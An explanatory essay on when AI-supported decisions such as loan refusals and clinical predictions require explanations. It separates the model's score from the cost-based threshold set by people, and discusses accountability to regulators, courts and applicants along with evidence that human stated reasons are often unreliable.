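# Explanation and Judgement in AI-Supported Decisions: When an Explanation Is Required and When It Can Be Dispensed With

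## What are an explanation, a decision and a judgement?

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for advice on whether to grant someone a loan, what a scan shows, whom to interview and who qualifies for a benefit. The system usually supplies a prediction, such as the chance that a borrower will repay, and a person or an organisation acts on it. For many of these systems, even the engineers who built them cannot say why a particular case received a particular answer. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about when a decision based on such advice needs an explanation and when something else, such as a record of good results, is enough.

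Some people hold that a sufficiently accurate AI system needs no explanation, because better outcomes are what matter. Others hold that people have a claim to reasons even when a system produces better outcomes. The disagreement is hard to settle because an adviser that can give no reasons may still be the more accurate one. Buijsman (2026) discusses this dispute in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* and reports a 2023 experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues asked people to tell deceptive hotel reviews from honest ones. People working alone could have given reasons for their verdicts, but nearly half of those verdicts were wrong. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time, while the AI system was right 86 per cent of the time.

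### Explanation, justification and opacity

An explanation is an account a person can follow of how particular inputs led to a particular decision. A justification gives reasons why the decision was acceptable, and may hold even if no one can say how the decision was made. In the standard example, it is reasonable for patients to take a prescribed drug without knowing how it works in the body, because regulators have scrutinised it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* records Boris Babic of the University of Toronto making this comparison at a 2022 panel. Conversely, a lender can clearly explain that it turned someone down because of the street they live on, yet have no justification for doing so. Accountability, in which a decision-maker must answer to others who can question the decision and impose consequences, calls for both explanation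 and justification.

Buijsman distinguishes epistemic justification, which entitles someone to believe a system's output, from normative justification, which entitles someone to use the system on people, given the consequences of its mistakes. A good reason to believe a forecast is therefore not enough to justify acting on it.

A system is opaque when people can observe its outputs but nobody can state the reasons for any one output in terms people understand. Engineers can inspect every arithmetical operation in a large neural network, but there are too many to survey, and no single operation corresponds to anything a reader would recognise as a consideration. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that secrecy can produce a similar result when a company refuses to publish its formula.

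An interpretable model, by contrast, is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes. It predicts about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use, which takes more than 130 inputs.

That comparison helps show how often the opening puzzle arises. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the common view that accuracy and interpretability conflict, since complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Rudin calls it a myth that they must conflict. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that competing algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and that the larger gains came from reading the results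 and correcting errors in the data. Her claim is strongest for records with meaningful columns, such as income or past arrests, and so applies to loan files. The case for complex models is better for images and sound. The studies that Buijsman cites find no clear inverse relation between accuracy and interpretability overall. So the puzzle does arise for some tasks, but an organisation that appeals to it ought to have tried a simple model first.

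When a system is opaque, engineers can still produce a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the system's output generated afterwards by a separate method. Rudin prefers not to call these accounts explanations, because one that matched the system perfectly would make the system unnecessary. Post hoc explanations vary in faithfulness, which is how closely they match the system.

### From data to decision: a loan

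Prediction and decision are separate steps, although software often delivers them together. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set out the steps for lending in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. The bank wants to know whether a person will repay. It cannot observe this, so it collects features it can observe, such as income, age and existing debts. A model turns these features into a probability. A decision threshold, the cutoff between a yes and a no, turns that probability into an approval or a refusal, and the bank then acts on it.

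Suppose a lender earns 1,000 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses 4,000 if the borrower defaults. If it refuses the loan, it gains and loses nothing.

| | Applicant would repay | Applicant would default |
|---|---|---|
| Lend | +1,000 | −4,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Write $p$ for the chance of repayment. Lending pays, on average, only when

$$1000\,p - 4000\,(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{4000}{5000} = 0.80.$$

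The lender refuses a loan to an applicant with a score of 0.78. If it lent to a hundred such applicants, it would expect to earn 78,000 from those who repay and lose 88,000 on those who don't, an average loss of 100 per loan.

The lender refuses all of those hundred people, although 78 would have repaid, and by its own figures it is right to do so. Elkan (2001) states in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be optimal to act as if one outcome were true even when the other is more probable. A refusal at 0.78 therefore means that a 22 per cent chance of default is more than the lender will accept at these prices, not that it expects this applicant to default.

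The same rule works for any pair of costs. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing*, a 2026 paper on factory approvals, states it in terms of failure. Its framework approves when the probability of failure is no higher than the cost of a false rejection divided by the combined cost of both errors. For the loan, that limit is 1,000 divided by 5,000, or a 20 per cent chance of default, which is equivalent to the 0.80 threshold for the probability of repayment.

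The calculation can go wrong if the probabilities aren't calibrated or if the lender measures gains and losses from different starting points. Calibrated means that, for example, about 78 in 100 applicants who score 0.78 repay. Elkan found the second mistake in a well-known set of German credit data. Its cost table counts the profit missed by refusing a good customer as a cost to the bank, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same whoever the customer was. If the lender in the example enters +1,000 for making a good loan and also −1,000 for refusing one, it counts the same profit twice. Its threshold then falls to about 0.67, and the applicant at 0.78 gets the loan.

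If a lender doesn't choose a threshold, its software will apply a default one. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the manual for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the default threshold for a yes-or-no prediction as a probability of 0.5. That suits a decision in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In the loan example, the lender would approve an applicant with a score of 0.55 and should expect to lose 1,250 on the loan. The manual's demonstration uses the German data, where a bad loan counts as five times worse than a missed good one. Moving the threshold away from 0.5 reduced the total cost of errors on the test cases from 232 to 134, with no change to the method that produced the probabilities.

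### Why 0.78?

The refused applicant may want to know two different things. One is why the prediction was 0.78 and not 0.85. Post hoc methods address this question, and three of them recur throughout the literature.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The method generates many altered versions of the applicant's file, records the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving the most influence to the versions closest to the real file. The weights in this sum indicate which features raise or lower the score for similar applicants. For example, existing debt might lower the score and steady employment might raise it.

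SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced, divides the difference between the model's average prediction and this applicant's score among the features. If the average were 0.86 and the applicant's score 0.78, SHAP might assign −0.07 to short credit history, −0.05 to existing debt and +0.04 to income. A feature's contribution can depend on which other features the calculation has already included, so the method averages over every possible order.

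A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. For the applicant who scored 0.78, a program would search for a small change to the file that raises the score above 0.80. It might report that the lender would have approved the application if the applicant had 2,000 less in existing debt. One refusal usually has several such explanations, and the smallest change is not always the most useful one, because it may involve something the applicant cannot change, such as their age.

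LIME and SHAP leave out the threshold when applied to the score. A counterfactual search needs the threshold to find a change that would cross it, but takes the threshold as given. An applicant who learns that 0.81 would have been enough can tell roughly where the threshold is, but not why it was set there.

### Who decided what a mistake costs?

The applicant's other question is about the 0.80, which rests on somebody's decision that a default counts four times as much as a missed good loan. That decision is a judgement, meaning a decision that neither the facts nor a rule can settle, so someone must weigh considerations and stand by the result. Economists use the word in a related but narrower sense. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* treats recent AI as an improvement in prediction and reserves "judgment" for working out what each outcome is worth. Its model has the same structure as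 the loan table, with a risky action whose payoff depends on the outcome and a safe action whose payoff is fixed. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, add that people exercise judgement when nobody can describe the objective well enough to code it. On either usage, whoever set the 4,000 and the 1,000 exercised judgement, and the clerk or program that later compares 0.78 with 0.80 does not.

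Philosophers of science use the term inductive risk for the risk of error in acting on evidence short of proof, and for the choice of how much of that risk to accept. Rudner (1953) makes the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No evidence verifies a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares testing a drug for a lethal quantity of poison with testing a batch of belt buckles for defects. People rightly demand far more certainty about the drug because of the value of a life, which laboratory measurements cannot establish.

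Explaining the model cannot answer this question, because the model does not include the costs. A second lender might buy the same system and give the same applicant the same 0.78, but lose only 3,000 on each defaulter because it recovers more. Its threshold would be 0.75, so it would lend. A complete account of how the system reached 0.78 would be identical at both lenders. An interpretable system would not help either, since the applicant could check every step up to 0.78 and still not know why it is too low for the first lender.

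The threshold can also reflect harm to the applicant. The table above puts a zero where the lender refuses someone who would have repaid, which is correct for the lender's cash but leaves out the person who did not get the loan. A public lender might decide to count this harm too, and value it at 1,000. The threshold then falls to about 0.67, as it did when the careless lender counted its profit twice. The same number in that cell can therefore be an accounting error or a moral position, and one has to ask the people who entered it to find out which.

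Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists could report only a probability and leave others to decide what to do with it. The lending process seems to work this way, since the modeller supplies the 0.78 and the bank sets the threshold of 0.80. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value, on evidence that somebody thought sufficient. He has a point, because someone chose the records and the type of model, and an equally defensible choice might have produced 0.81. But this shows only that value judgements can enter the prediction as well as the decision. The applicant can still ask why the model predicted 0.78 and why the bank set the threshold at 0.80, and an answer to the first question does not answer the second.

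In practice, developers can also make them hard to tell apart. Elkan proved a formula for building costs into the training data, so that a standard program with a cut-off of 0.5 makes cost-sensitive decisions. For this loan, the formula counts every past defaulter four times. In theory the decisions are the same, but the applicant's score falls from 0.78 to 0.47. An applicant who asked for an explanation would hear why the system rates them as more likely than not to default, although they are not. Elkan recommends training on the data as they stand and applying the costs afterwards. He does so because reweighting has little effect on some standard methods, but keeping the steps separate also lets an applicant or a regulator find the 4,000 and dispute it.

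## Who needs an explanation, and what for?

An engineer repairing the lender's model and an applicant disputing a refusal may both ask for an explanation, but for different purposes. The engineer wants to know how the system behaves to build, correct or monitor it, while the applicant wants someone at the lender to answer for the decision. An explanation written for the engineer can therefore be accurate without helping the applicant dispute the refusal.

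*Is Explanation the Real Key Factor for Innovation?* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a cash machine. A customer types "one hundred" instead of "100" and the withdrawal fails. The program that converts text into numbers reports a letter at the start of the input. That report is correct, and a programmer could use it, but the customer needs to know that the machine accepts only digits. More detail from the conversion program would not help, because the program has no information about customers or withdrawals.

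Most explanations in use have served engineers. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) found that most organisations' deployments of explanation methods helped machine-learning engineers debug the model, and few were for the people the model affected. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites similar findings from other fields. There is nothing wrong with this use. If an engineer discovers that a model reads blank fields as zeros and corrects it, everyone with a blank field in their file benefits, but the organisation does not become answerable to them.

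### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, a definition several writers on AI have adopted. The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and the forum is whoever can call the actor to account, such as a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor must explain and justify the conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a damaged reputation.

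Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but his definition also fits a lender that has to answer to a regulator or a court. Publishing information is not enough to meet the definition, because nobody in particular has to examine it. A lender could put its model's entire code online and still be unaccountable if nobody had the standing to question it. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, may only be able to criticise the lender and leave others to act on the criticism. An applicant therefore has a forum if they can complain to an ombudsman, but not if they can only telephone the lender.

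Engineering explanations seldom serve accountability because the actor must account for its conduct. A SHAP chart describes a score, while the lender's conduct includes buying the system, choosing the records, setting the threshold and declining to look again at a disputed file. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that an explanation serves accountability only if it shows what different people contributed to the outcome. Those contributions can be hard to separate, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. At a lender, the contributors might include a software supplier, a data team, a risk committee and a loan officer, none of whom appears in the chart.

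Even a good explanation of conduct may lead to no consequences. In *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) argue that explaining and facing consequences are separate features of accountability, and that one can occur without the other. After an accident, more people usually owe an explanation than can be held responsible. An employee may have to give evidence in court about a harm for which only the employer is liable. Conversely, under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, a defendant may have to pay without having to justify their conduct. At the lender, the modeller may be the only person who can explain the 0.78, while the director who approved the threshold answers to the regulator.

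Porter and colleagues worry that organisations could use explanations to avoid consequences. This worry seems reasonable, since a lender can easily produce a feature chart for every refusal without having to change any decision.

### Cause, motive and justification

When a forum asks an actor why something happened, it may want a cause, a motive or a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates motive from justification with the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may help to reduce child obesity, and that may justify it even if the government had a bad motive, such as enriching those of its members who had invested in a seller of low-sugar drinks.

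In the loan case, the applicant's short credit history caused the system to calculate a low score. This cause is nobody's motive, and it does not show that the refusal was acceptable. The motives belong to people at the lender, who perhaps bought the system to save on staff. The justification is an argument that a lender with these losses may properly refuse someone with this risk of default.

Porter and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine between causal claims and justifications. It is a causal claim that insulin lowered a patient's glucose, and a justification that insulin was the right prescription because simpler treatments had failed and it was likely to preserve life. Explanation methods can show which facts about the patient most influenced a recommendation of insulin, but the people who developed or used the system have to explain why insulin was right.

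Yeung and Weller (2018), in *How is 'transparency' understood by legal scholars and the machine learning community?*, write that establishing the legal justification of a decision requires an explanation, but that having one is not enough. The explanation must also show that the decision-maker had the authority to decide, took no forbidden factor into account and reached a result within legal bounds. Patients can reasonably take a drug without knowing how it works because regulators judge it largely by its results, which trials can establish. But a rule against considering an applicant's race concerns how the lender reached the decision, and nobody can check that without some account of what went into it.

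People can easily supply a justification that sounds like a cause. At a 2022 panel recorded by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Babic described a case in which a judge denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk tells the prisoner that the reason was their orange shirt. The clerk has only found, after the fact, something that fits the outcome.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, give a fuller version. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, which this prisoner had not. The clerk could also have noticed that everyone who got parole was wearing a blue T-shirt. Both patterns fit the decisions, and the clerk has no evidence that either influenced the judge. The diploma explanation is the more misleading of the two because people will believe it, since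 a missing diploma could justify a refusal and a T-shirt could not. Campaigners might put pressure on the judge over the use of diplomas even if the judge had never considered them. Babic and Cohen think that LIME and SHAP behave much like the clerk. Whether that criticism holds depends on how faithful those methods are to the model they explain.

Hadfield (2021), in *Explanation and justification*, puts less weight on the real grounds for a decision. She argues for "justifiable AI", whose decisions can be shown to be consistent with a society's rules and norms. On her view, as Babic and Cohen report it, a bank may give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that fits the file, such as a low income, whether or not it led to the refusal. They reply with the example of a judge who sentences Black defendants harshly and cites their lack of remorse, but never cites it against white defendants.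 The practice is racist even though each sentence has a legitimate reason on paper.

The reply works against any decision-maker who can pick a new reason for each case. But detecting that the judge does this means comparing many cases, which a regulator can do and a single defendant usually cannot. A forum that hears one case therefore needs the actual grounds more than a forum that can examine thousands does.

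### Five readers of one refusal

Gillis and Simons hold that an explanation's form should depend on who is justifying what to whom. The applicant who scored 0.78 when the lender required 0.80 might have repaid loans abroad for ten years before moving, with their credit history left blank in the lender's file. Everything in the last column of the table would still be true.

| Reader | Question | Explanation that answers it | Accurate but useless |
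|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Is the model working properly, and if not, where is the fault? | Across thousands of files, the model treats a blank credit history as zero months | A default costs the lender four times what a good loan earns |
| Loan officer | Should I accept this refusal or refer the case? | A short credit history did most to lower the score, and the model has no foreign records | A ranking of the features that matter most across all applicants |
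| Applicant | Was this a mistake, and what can I do about it? | The lender counted your credit history as zero months; send your foreign records to this address for a review | Credit history contributed −0.07, starting from an average score of 0.86 |
| Regulator | Does the lender treat its applicants lawfully? | Refusal and error rates for people with and without foreign histories, the grounds for the 0.80, and who approved it | This applicant would have got the loan with 2,000 less debt |
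| Court | Did the lender breach a duty to this applicant? | What the lender relied on in this case, who chose it, and what they knew at the time | The model predicts repayment well on average |

Information that is useless to one reader may be what another needs. The cost of a default does not help a developer find a fault, but a regulator examining the threshold would ask for it. A regulator can learn nothing about the lender's other applicants from the sum of 2,000, but an applicant who accepts the refusal and wants recourse could act on it. An applicant told that they would have got the loan had they been six years older couldn't use this as advice, but might well use it in a complaint about age discrimination.

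The loan officer can also change roles. At first, the officer reads an explanation to decide whether to refer the case. If the officer accepts the refusal and the applicant complains, a manager may ask why, and the officer becomes an actor who must answer for the decision. The explanation that helped the officer decide may not be enough to justify the decision later, for example if it disappeared from the screen when the officer closed the file.

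Bovens writes that organisations face a problem of many eyes when they answer to several forums, each with its own criteria and demands for information. Even if the lender used an interpretable model, the regulator would still lack the refusal rates and the court would not know who knew what. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, likewise holds that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc explanation necessarily gives recipients what they need.

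### Who writes for whom

Researchers have begun to match explanation methods to readers. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025; XAI stands for explainable AI) recommends methods such as LIME and SHAP for developers and auditors, and counterfactual explanations for auditors, professionals who use a system's output, and the people it affects. It reserves methods that trace a network's internal mechanisms for developers. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a review of research on interpreting language models, also found that people other than developers take less interest in a model's internal components. Dhar and colleagues based their recommendations on what each group is trying to do and did not test them on readers.

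*Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) distinguishes the evidence in an explanation from its communication. After choosing a suitable method and getting a correct set of SHAP values, someone still has to turn those values into something the reader can use. In practice, a developer often does this.

Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested how well developers do this. They asked 194 graduate students, most of whom had worked or interned in software or data science, to write explanations for nurses and patients about a device that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. The researchers judged that people without expertise in machine learning probably could not understand 88 per cent of the results. Nearly all the explanations of individual diagnoses in the first experiment highlighted parts of the photograph, often without saying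 what the highlighting meant, and one participant printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels.

Instructions made little difference. In their first experiment, Nahar and colleagues varied the length and stated purpose of a written policy that called for plain language, but participants largely ignored it. When the researchers graded participants on compliance in the second experiment, more participants listed the device's limitations and mentioned how to report harm, but their explanations were hardly easier to follow. Only four explanations of individual diagnoses met the required reading level, that of a pupil of about fourteen.

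The participants were students with no access to nurses or patients, and the researchers judged the results, so the 88 per cent figure may not hold for a company with a design team. But unlike many working developers, the students had just attended lectures on explanation and its pitfalls.

The clinical norms that Nahar and colleagues describe call for only the result, what the patient should do next, and whom to contact with doubts. The policy added the personal data used. A handout like this barely explains the model. It suits a patient deciding whether to see a specialist, but a patient who later sues over a missed diagnosis would need much more.

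### Current and future patients

In medicine, an explanation may matter most to people who are not yet ill. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* that accuracy is usually enough for the patient now in the clinic. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit may follow a system that is more accurate than any other available tool, even if nobody can say why it works. They treat accuracy as part of explainability, although it gives the doctor a justification for relying on the system rather than an explanation of why it works.

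Future patients benefit from a causal explanation, by which Pierce and colleagues mean an account of the illness, not the software. Their example is acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, in patients with sepsis. Many of these patients die, but a drug that completely prevented the kidney injury might save few of them, because sepsis can also kill in other ways. Researchers cannot learn how many lives the drug would save from a model that accurately predicts kidney injury, or from a list of the features behind its predictions. They have to find out how much the kidney injury itself contributes to the deaths.

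A causal explanation can also mislead the doctor treating today's patient. Dopamine increases urine flow, so doctors used to give it to prevent kidney injury. Randomised trials then linked it to more kidney injury and higher mortality, and doctors abandoned the practice.

The division between current and future patients is not quite this sharp. Pierce and colleagues accept that accuracy across a group cannot reveal a mistake about an unusual individual. A model for lung disease, for example, might rely on the type of X-ray machine and fail when a hospital with different machines adopts it, and the first people affected would be current patients. Their doctors also need to know what a prediction means. A review that Pierce and colleagues cite found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury among the models that predict it, and a doctor who doesn't know which one a model uses can't tell what treatment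 a warning calls for.

After a patient dies, the family may ask who brought the system into the hospital and whether anyone had tested it on similar patients. These questions are about people's conduct, so neither accuracy nor an explanation of how kidneys fail will answer them.

### When a debugging note becomes evidence

Engineering and accountability can draw on the same facts. Suppose that in March an engineer at the lender notices that the model treats a blank credit history as zero months, and writes this in the fault log. In April a manager postpones the repair to save money. In June the lender refuses the applicant from abroad. The engineer can use the log entry to identify what to repair, and a court can use it as evidence that the lender had known about the fault for three months.

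The two kinds of explanation therefore differ in their use, and one person may need both. Dhar and colleagues note that a developer may act as an auditor when an organisation reviews its own model. The log entry becomes part of an account of conduct once someone connects it to the manager's choice, the date and a duty to applicants.

Porter and colleagues say that an explanation of how a system led to a bad outcome is often necessary, but not sufficient, to establish who should be held responsible. In this case, someone would also have to rerun the applicant's file with the correct credit history. If the score rose to 0.83, the applicant was refused because of the fault. If it rose only to 0.79, the lender would have refused them anyway, and their complaint about the outcome would be weaker, although the manager would still have to explain the delay.

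That test requires the model and the threshold as they were in June. An engineer who has repaired the fault has little reason to keep the old version and may overwrite it. But a lender that expects to answer for its refusals has to keep that version, along with the file and the name of whoever postponed the repair.

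## When must people give reasons, and how reliable are those reasons?

A lender needs to keep old versions of its model only if someone may later ask it to explain why it refused a loan. People don't owe anyone an explanation for most of their decisions, and the law does not require one even for some very serious decisions. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they made a decision, yet many proposals for AI take human practice as their standard and assume that people can usually give their real reasons.

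### Three conditions

Explaining a decision takes time that the decision-maker could spend on something else. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of doctors, who might make fewer mistakes if they explained every diagnosis to a colleague but would see fewer patients. New graduates therefore have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, while experienced doctors do not, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more.

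Doshi-Velez and her colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, looked for what the situations in which society does expect an explanation have in common. They found three conditions:

- The decision affects someone other than the person who made it.
- It would be useful to know whether the decision was a mistake, usually because someone could then compensate the victim or decide better next time.
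- There is some reason to suspect a mistake.

Investors who lose their own money don't have to explain their strategy to anyone, but if they lose a client's money, the client may well be entitled to an explanation. A gambler who wins at roulette doesn't owe the casino an explanation, even though the win affects it, because the casino has no claim to the money and could learn nothing reusable from the gambler's strategy.

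A decision can raise suspicion because it relied on something irrelevant or ignored something relevant, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon or a lender never checks an applicant's credit report. The outcome can also look wrong, as when two apparently identical applicants get different answers or a self-driving car swerves off an empty road. Sometimes the decision-maker's position is enough to raise suspicion. Company directors can enrich themselves at their shareholders' expense, so shareholders may want to hear the directors' reasons even when nothing seems wrong.

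The conditions are matters of degree. People may demand an explanation for a serious injury even when there is only slight evidence of a mistake, or for a minor harm when the evidence is strong. The table shows how the conditions apply to the cases Doshi-Velez and colleagues discuss.

| Decision | Affects someone else? | Useful to know of a mistake? | Reason to suspect one? | Explanation required? |
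|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investor loses own money | No | Only to the investor | Perhaps | No |
| Investor loses a client's money | Yes | Yes, the client may have a claim | The loss itself may be one | Probably |
| Gambler wins at roulette | Yes | No | No | No |
| New doctor makes a diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Inexperience | Yes, to a senior colleague |
| Experienced doctor makes a diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Only if something looks wrong | Not routinely |
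| Manufacturer sells a badly designed product | Yes | Not for deciding who pays | Yes | No, under strict liability |
| Judge passes sentence | Yes | Yes, the defendant can appeal | Not needed | Yes |
| Jury reaches a verdict | Yes | Yes | Makes no difference | No |

Strict liability fits the conditions better than it may seem to, because explaining the design would not change who pays. American law places the burden on manufacturers because they, unlike their customers, have the resources to inspect and test the products.

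In most American lawsuits, the complaining party must produce some evidence of wrongdoing before the other side has to explain anything. Judges and juries are exceptions to this pattern. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must explain it even if nobody suspects a mistake, while a jury never has to explain its verdict, however odd it looks.

### When opacity hides the grounds for suspicion

The lender's model read the blank credit history of the applicant from abroad as zero months. The applicant easily meets two of the conditions, because the refusal affects them and the lender could reverse it. Grounds for suspicion are harder to find, since the applicant sees only the refusal and not the misread field, which is the kind of faulty input that would justify demanding an explanation.

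The applicant also cannot compare the decision with those other people received. Suppose the lender refuses 200 of every 1,000 applicants with domestic credit histories and 350 of every 1,000 with foreign ones. A regulator with the lender's records would notice the difference, but no single applicant would. Requiring people to show grounds for suspicion before they get an explanation therefore gives the most protection to decision-makers with the most opaque systems. People who challenge a public agency may face another obstacle, because American courts usually presume that an agency's decision in a particular case was correct unless there is evidence against it.

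The law already avoids the problem in two ways. A sentencing judge must give an explanation even if nobody suspects a mistake, so that the defendant can detect one. And in disputes about jury selection, employment and housing, statistics showing that decisions disproportionately exclude people of one race or gender can be enough to require the decision-maker to explain, without evidence about what happened in any one person's case. A similar rule could work for the 350 refusals if someone outside the lender can see the figures.

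*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes that affected people should also have a right to test the system. Although a lawyer cannot cross-examine a model as they could a loan officer, a tester can check a model's decisions more precisely than most human decisions. If an applicant scored 0.73 and the threshold is 0.80, for example, the tester can change one fact in the file and see whether the decision changes.

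Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that people usually remember enough to explain a decision later, so nobody has to decide whether an explanation is worth producing until someone asks for one. An AI system keeps no record unless its designers build it to, so the lender must choose whether to keep the evidence before any applicant has a reason to complain. It is reasonable to ask for some ground for suspicion before requiring a full explanation, since each one burdens the lender, but not before requiring records or the statistics from which suspicion could arise.

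### What reasons are for, and why juries need not give them

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes of reason-giving in law. For example, an official who must write down why she is stopping someone's benefit payments may take more care and reach a better and more just decision. The claimant can use her reasons to prepare an appeal, or to judge that an appeal would fail. By giving reasons instead of just an order, she also acknowledges both herself and the claimant as people who act on reasons. Her reasons also make it easier for the claimant, and everyone else, to accept the agency's authority.

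Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also quote the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who observed that a reason is usually broader than the decision it supports. An official who stops a payment because the claimant's savings exceed a limit implies that she would do the same to anyone else over the limit. If she does not, the next claimant has grounds to complain.

Three of these purposes depend on a human decision-maker who feels the pressure to give reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that the explanations software generates for the people it affects serve only the fourth, authority, and do so dangerously well, because they can make a decision more acceptable without improving it. This is too pessimistic about appeals, since a claimant who learns that the agency has recorded the wrong savings can correct the figure, whether a person or a program wrote the notice. But they are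 right that a program's decisions do not become more careful just because it must produce explanations. If the duty to give reasons is to improve decisions, it has to fall on the people who choose the program, the data and the threshold.

Juries decide questions as serious as any that judges face, so not requiring them to give reasons needs a justification. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two. Jurors who had to answer to the public might prefer a popular verdict to a legally correct one, and opening verdicts to challenge could weaken confidence in trials and overburden the courts. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues add that jurors have to deliberate with one another, which restrains their judgement even though they don't give reasons.

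These arguments do not extend far beyond juries. Jurors decide one case, while a lender makes thousands of decisions under the same policy and profits from them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that an AI system feels no social pressure, so it does not need the protection the law gives jurors. The managers who deploy it do feel pressure, but mostly from their employer, and having to explain themselves to outsiders might counteract that pressure.

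Other people may also have good reasons not to explain a decision. Before 1969, American couples could divorce only by showing that one of them had done something wrong, such as adultery. California then dropped this requirement, and the other states followed as people came to see the decision as private. In *With no reason*, Zamir (2024) proposes that parties to a civil dispute be allowed to agree to a ruling without reasons, if the court approves, partly to reduce the courts' workload. This proposal depends on the parties' agreement, which a borrower who is refused a loan has not given.

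### Do people know their own reasons?

For most of these purposes, the reasons people give have to be roughly true. A claimant who appeals against an invented reason may disprove it and still be refused the payment. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people often misidentify the causes of their own behaviour. In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly about position, nearly all the shoppers denied that it had made any difference.

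Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often cannot directly observe what caused their choices, so they infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. On this account, the shoppers were like the court clerk who noticed a prisoner's missing diploma and assumed it was the judge's reason.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. In the rest, they defended the face they had rejected, sometimes praising features that only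 that face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

Neither experiment shows how often ordinary reasons are false. The stockings were identical, so any reason based on quality had to be wrong, whereas a loan officer's files record real differences between applicants. The photograph experiment shows that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they did not make, but few people have much at stake in choosing between two strangers' faces.

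Judges have to write down their reasons. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal, with small alterations. They varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant personal characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. The rate at which judges upheld the decision under appeal differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendant's characteristics.

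Spamann and Klöhn's estimate is uncertain because only about 16 of the 32 judges considered each defendant. In a later experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no sign that sympathy influenced them, but at best weak evidence that the law did. It is more certain that the judges' opinions in the 2016 experiment did not reveal what had made the difference. The researchers could see it only because they gave comparable judges the same case with different defendants.

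People may also misstate reasons they know well. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that demands for transparency make experts hide their actual reasons and invent others for the public. For example, an experienced social worker might visit a family because of something in a child's manner, but write that the child had missed two days of school, which a manager can check in the school register. The child did miss those days, but that isn't why the social worker decided to visit.

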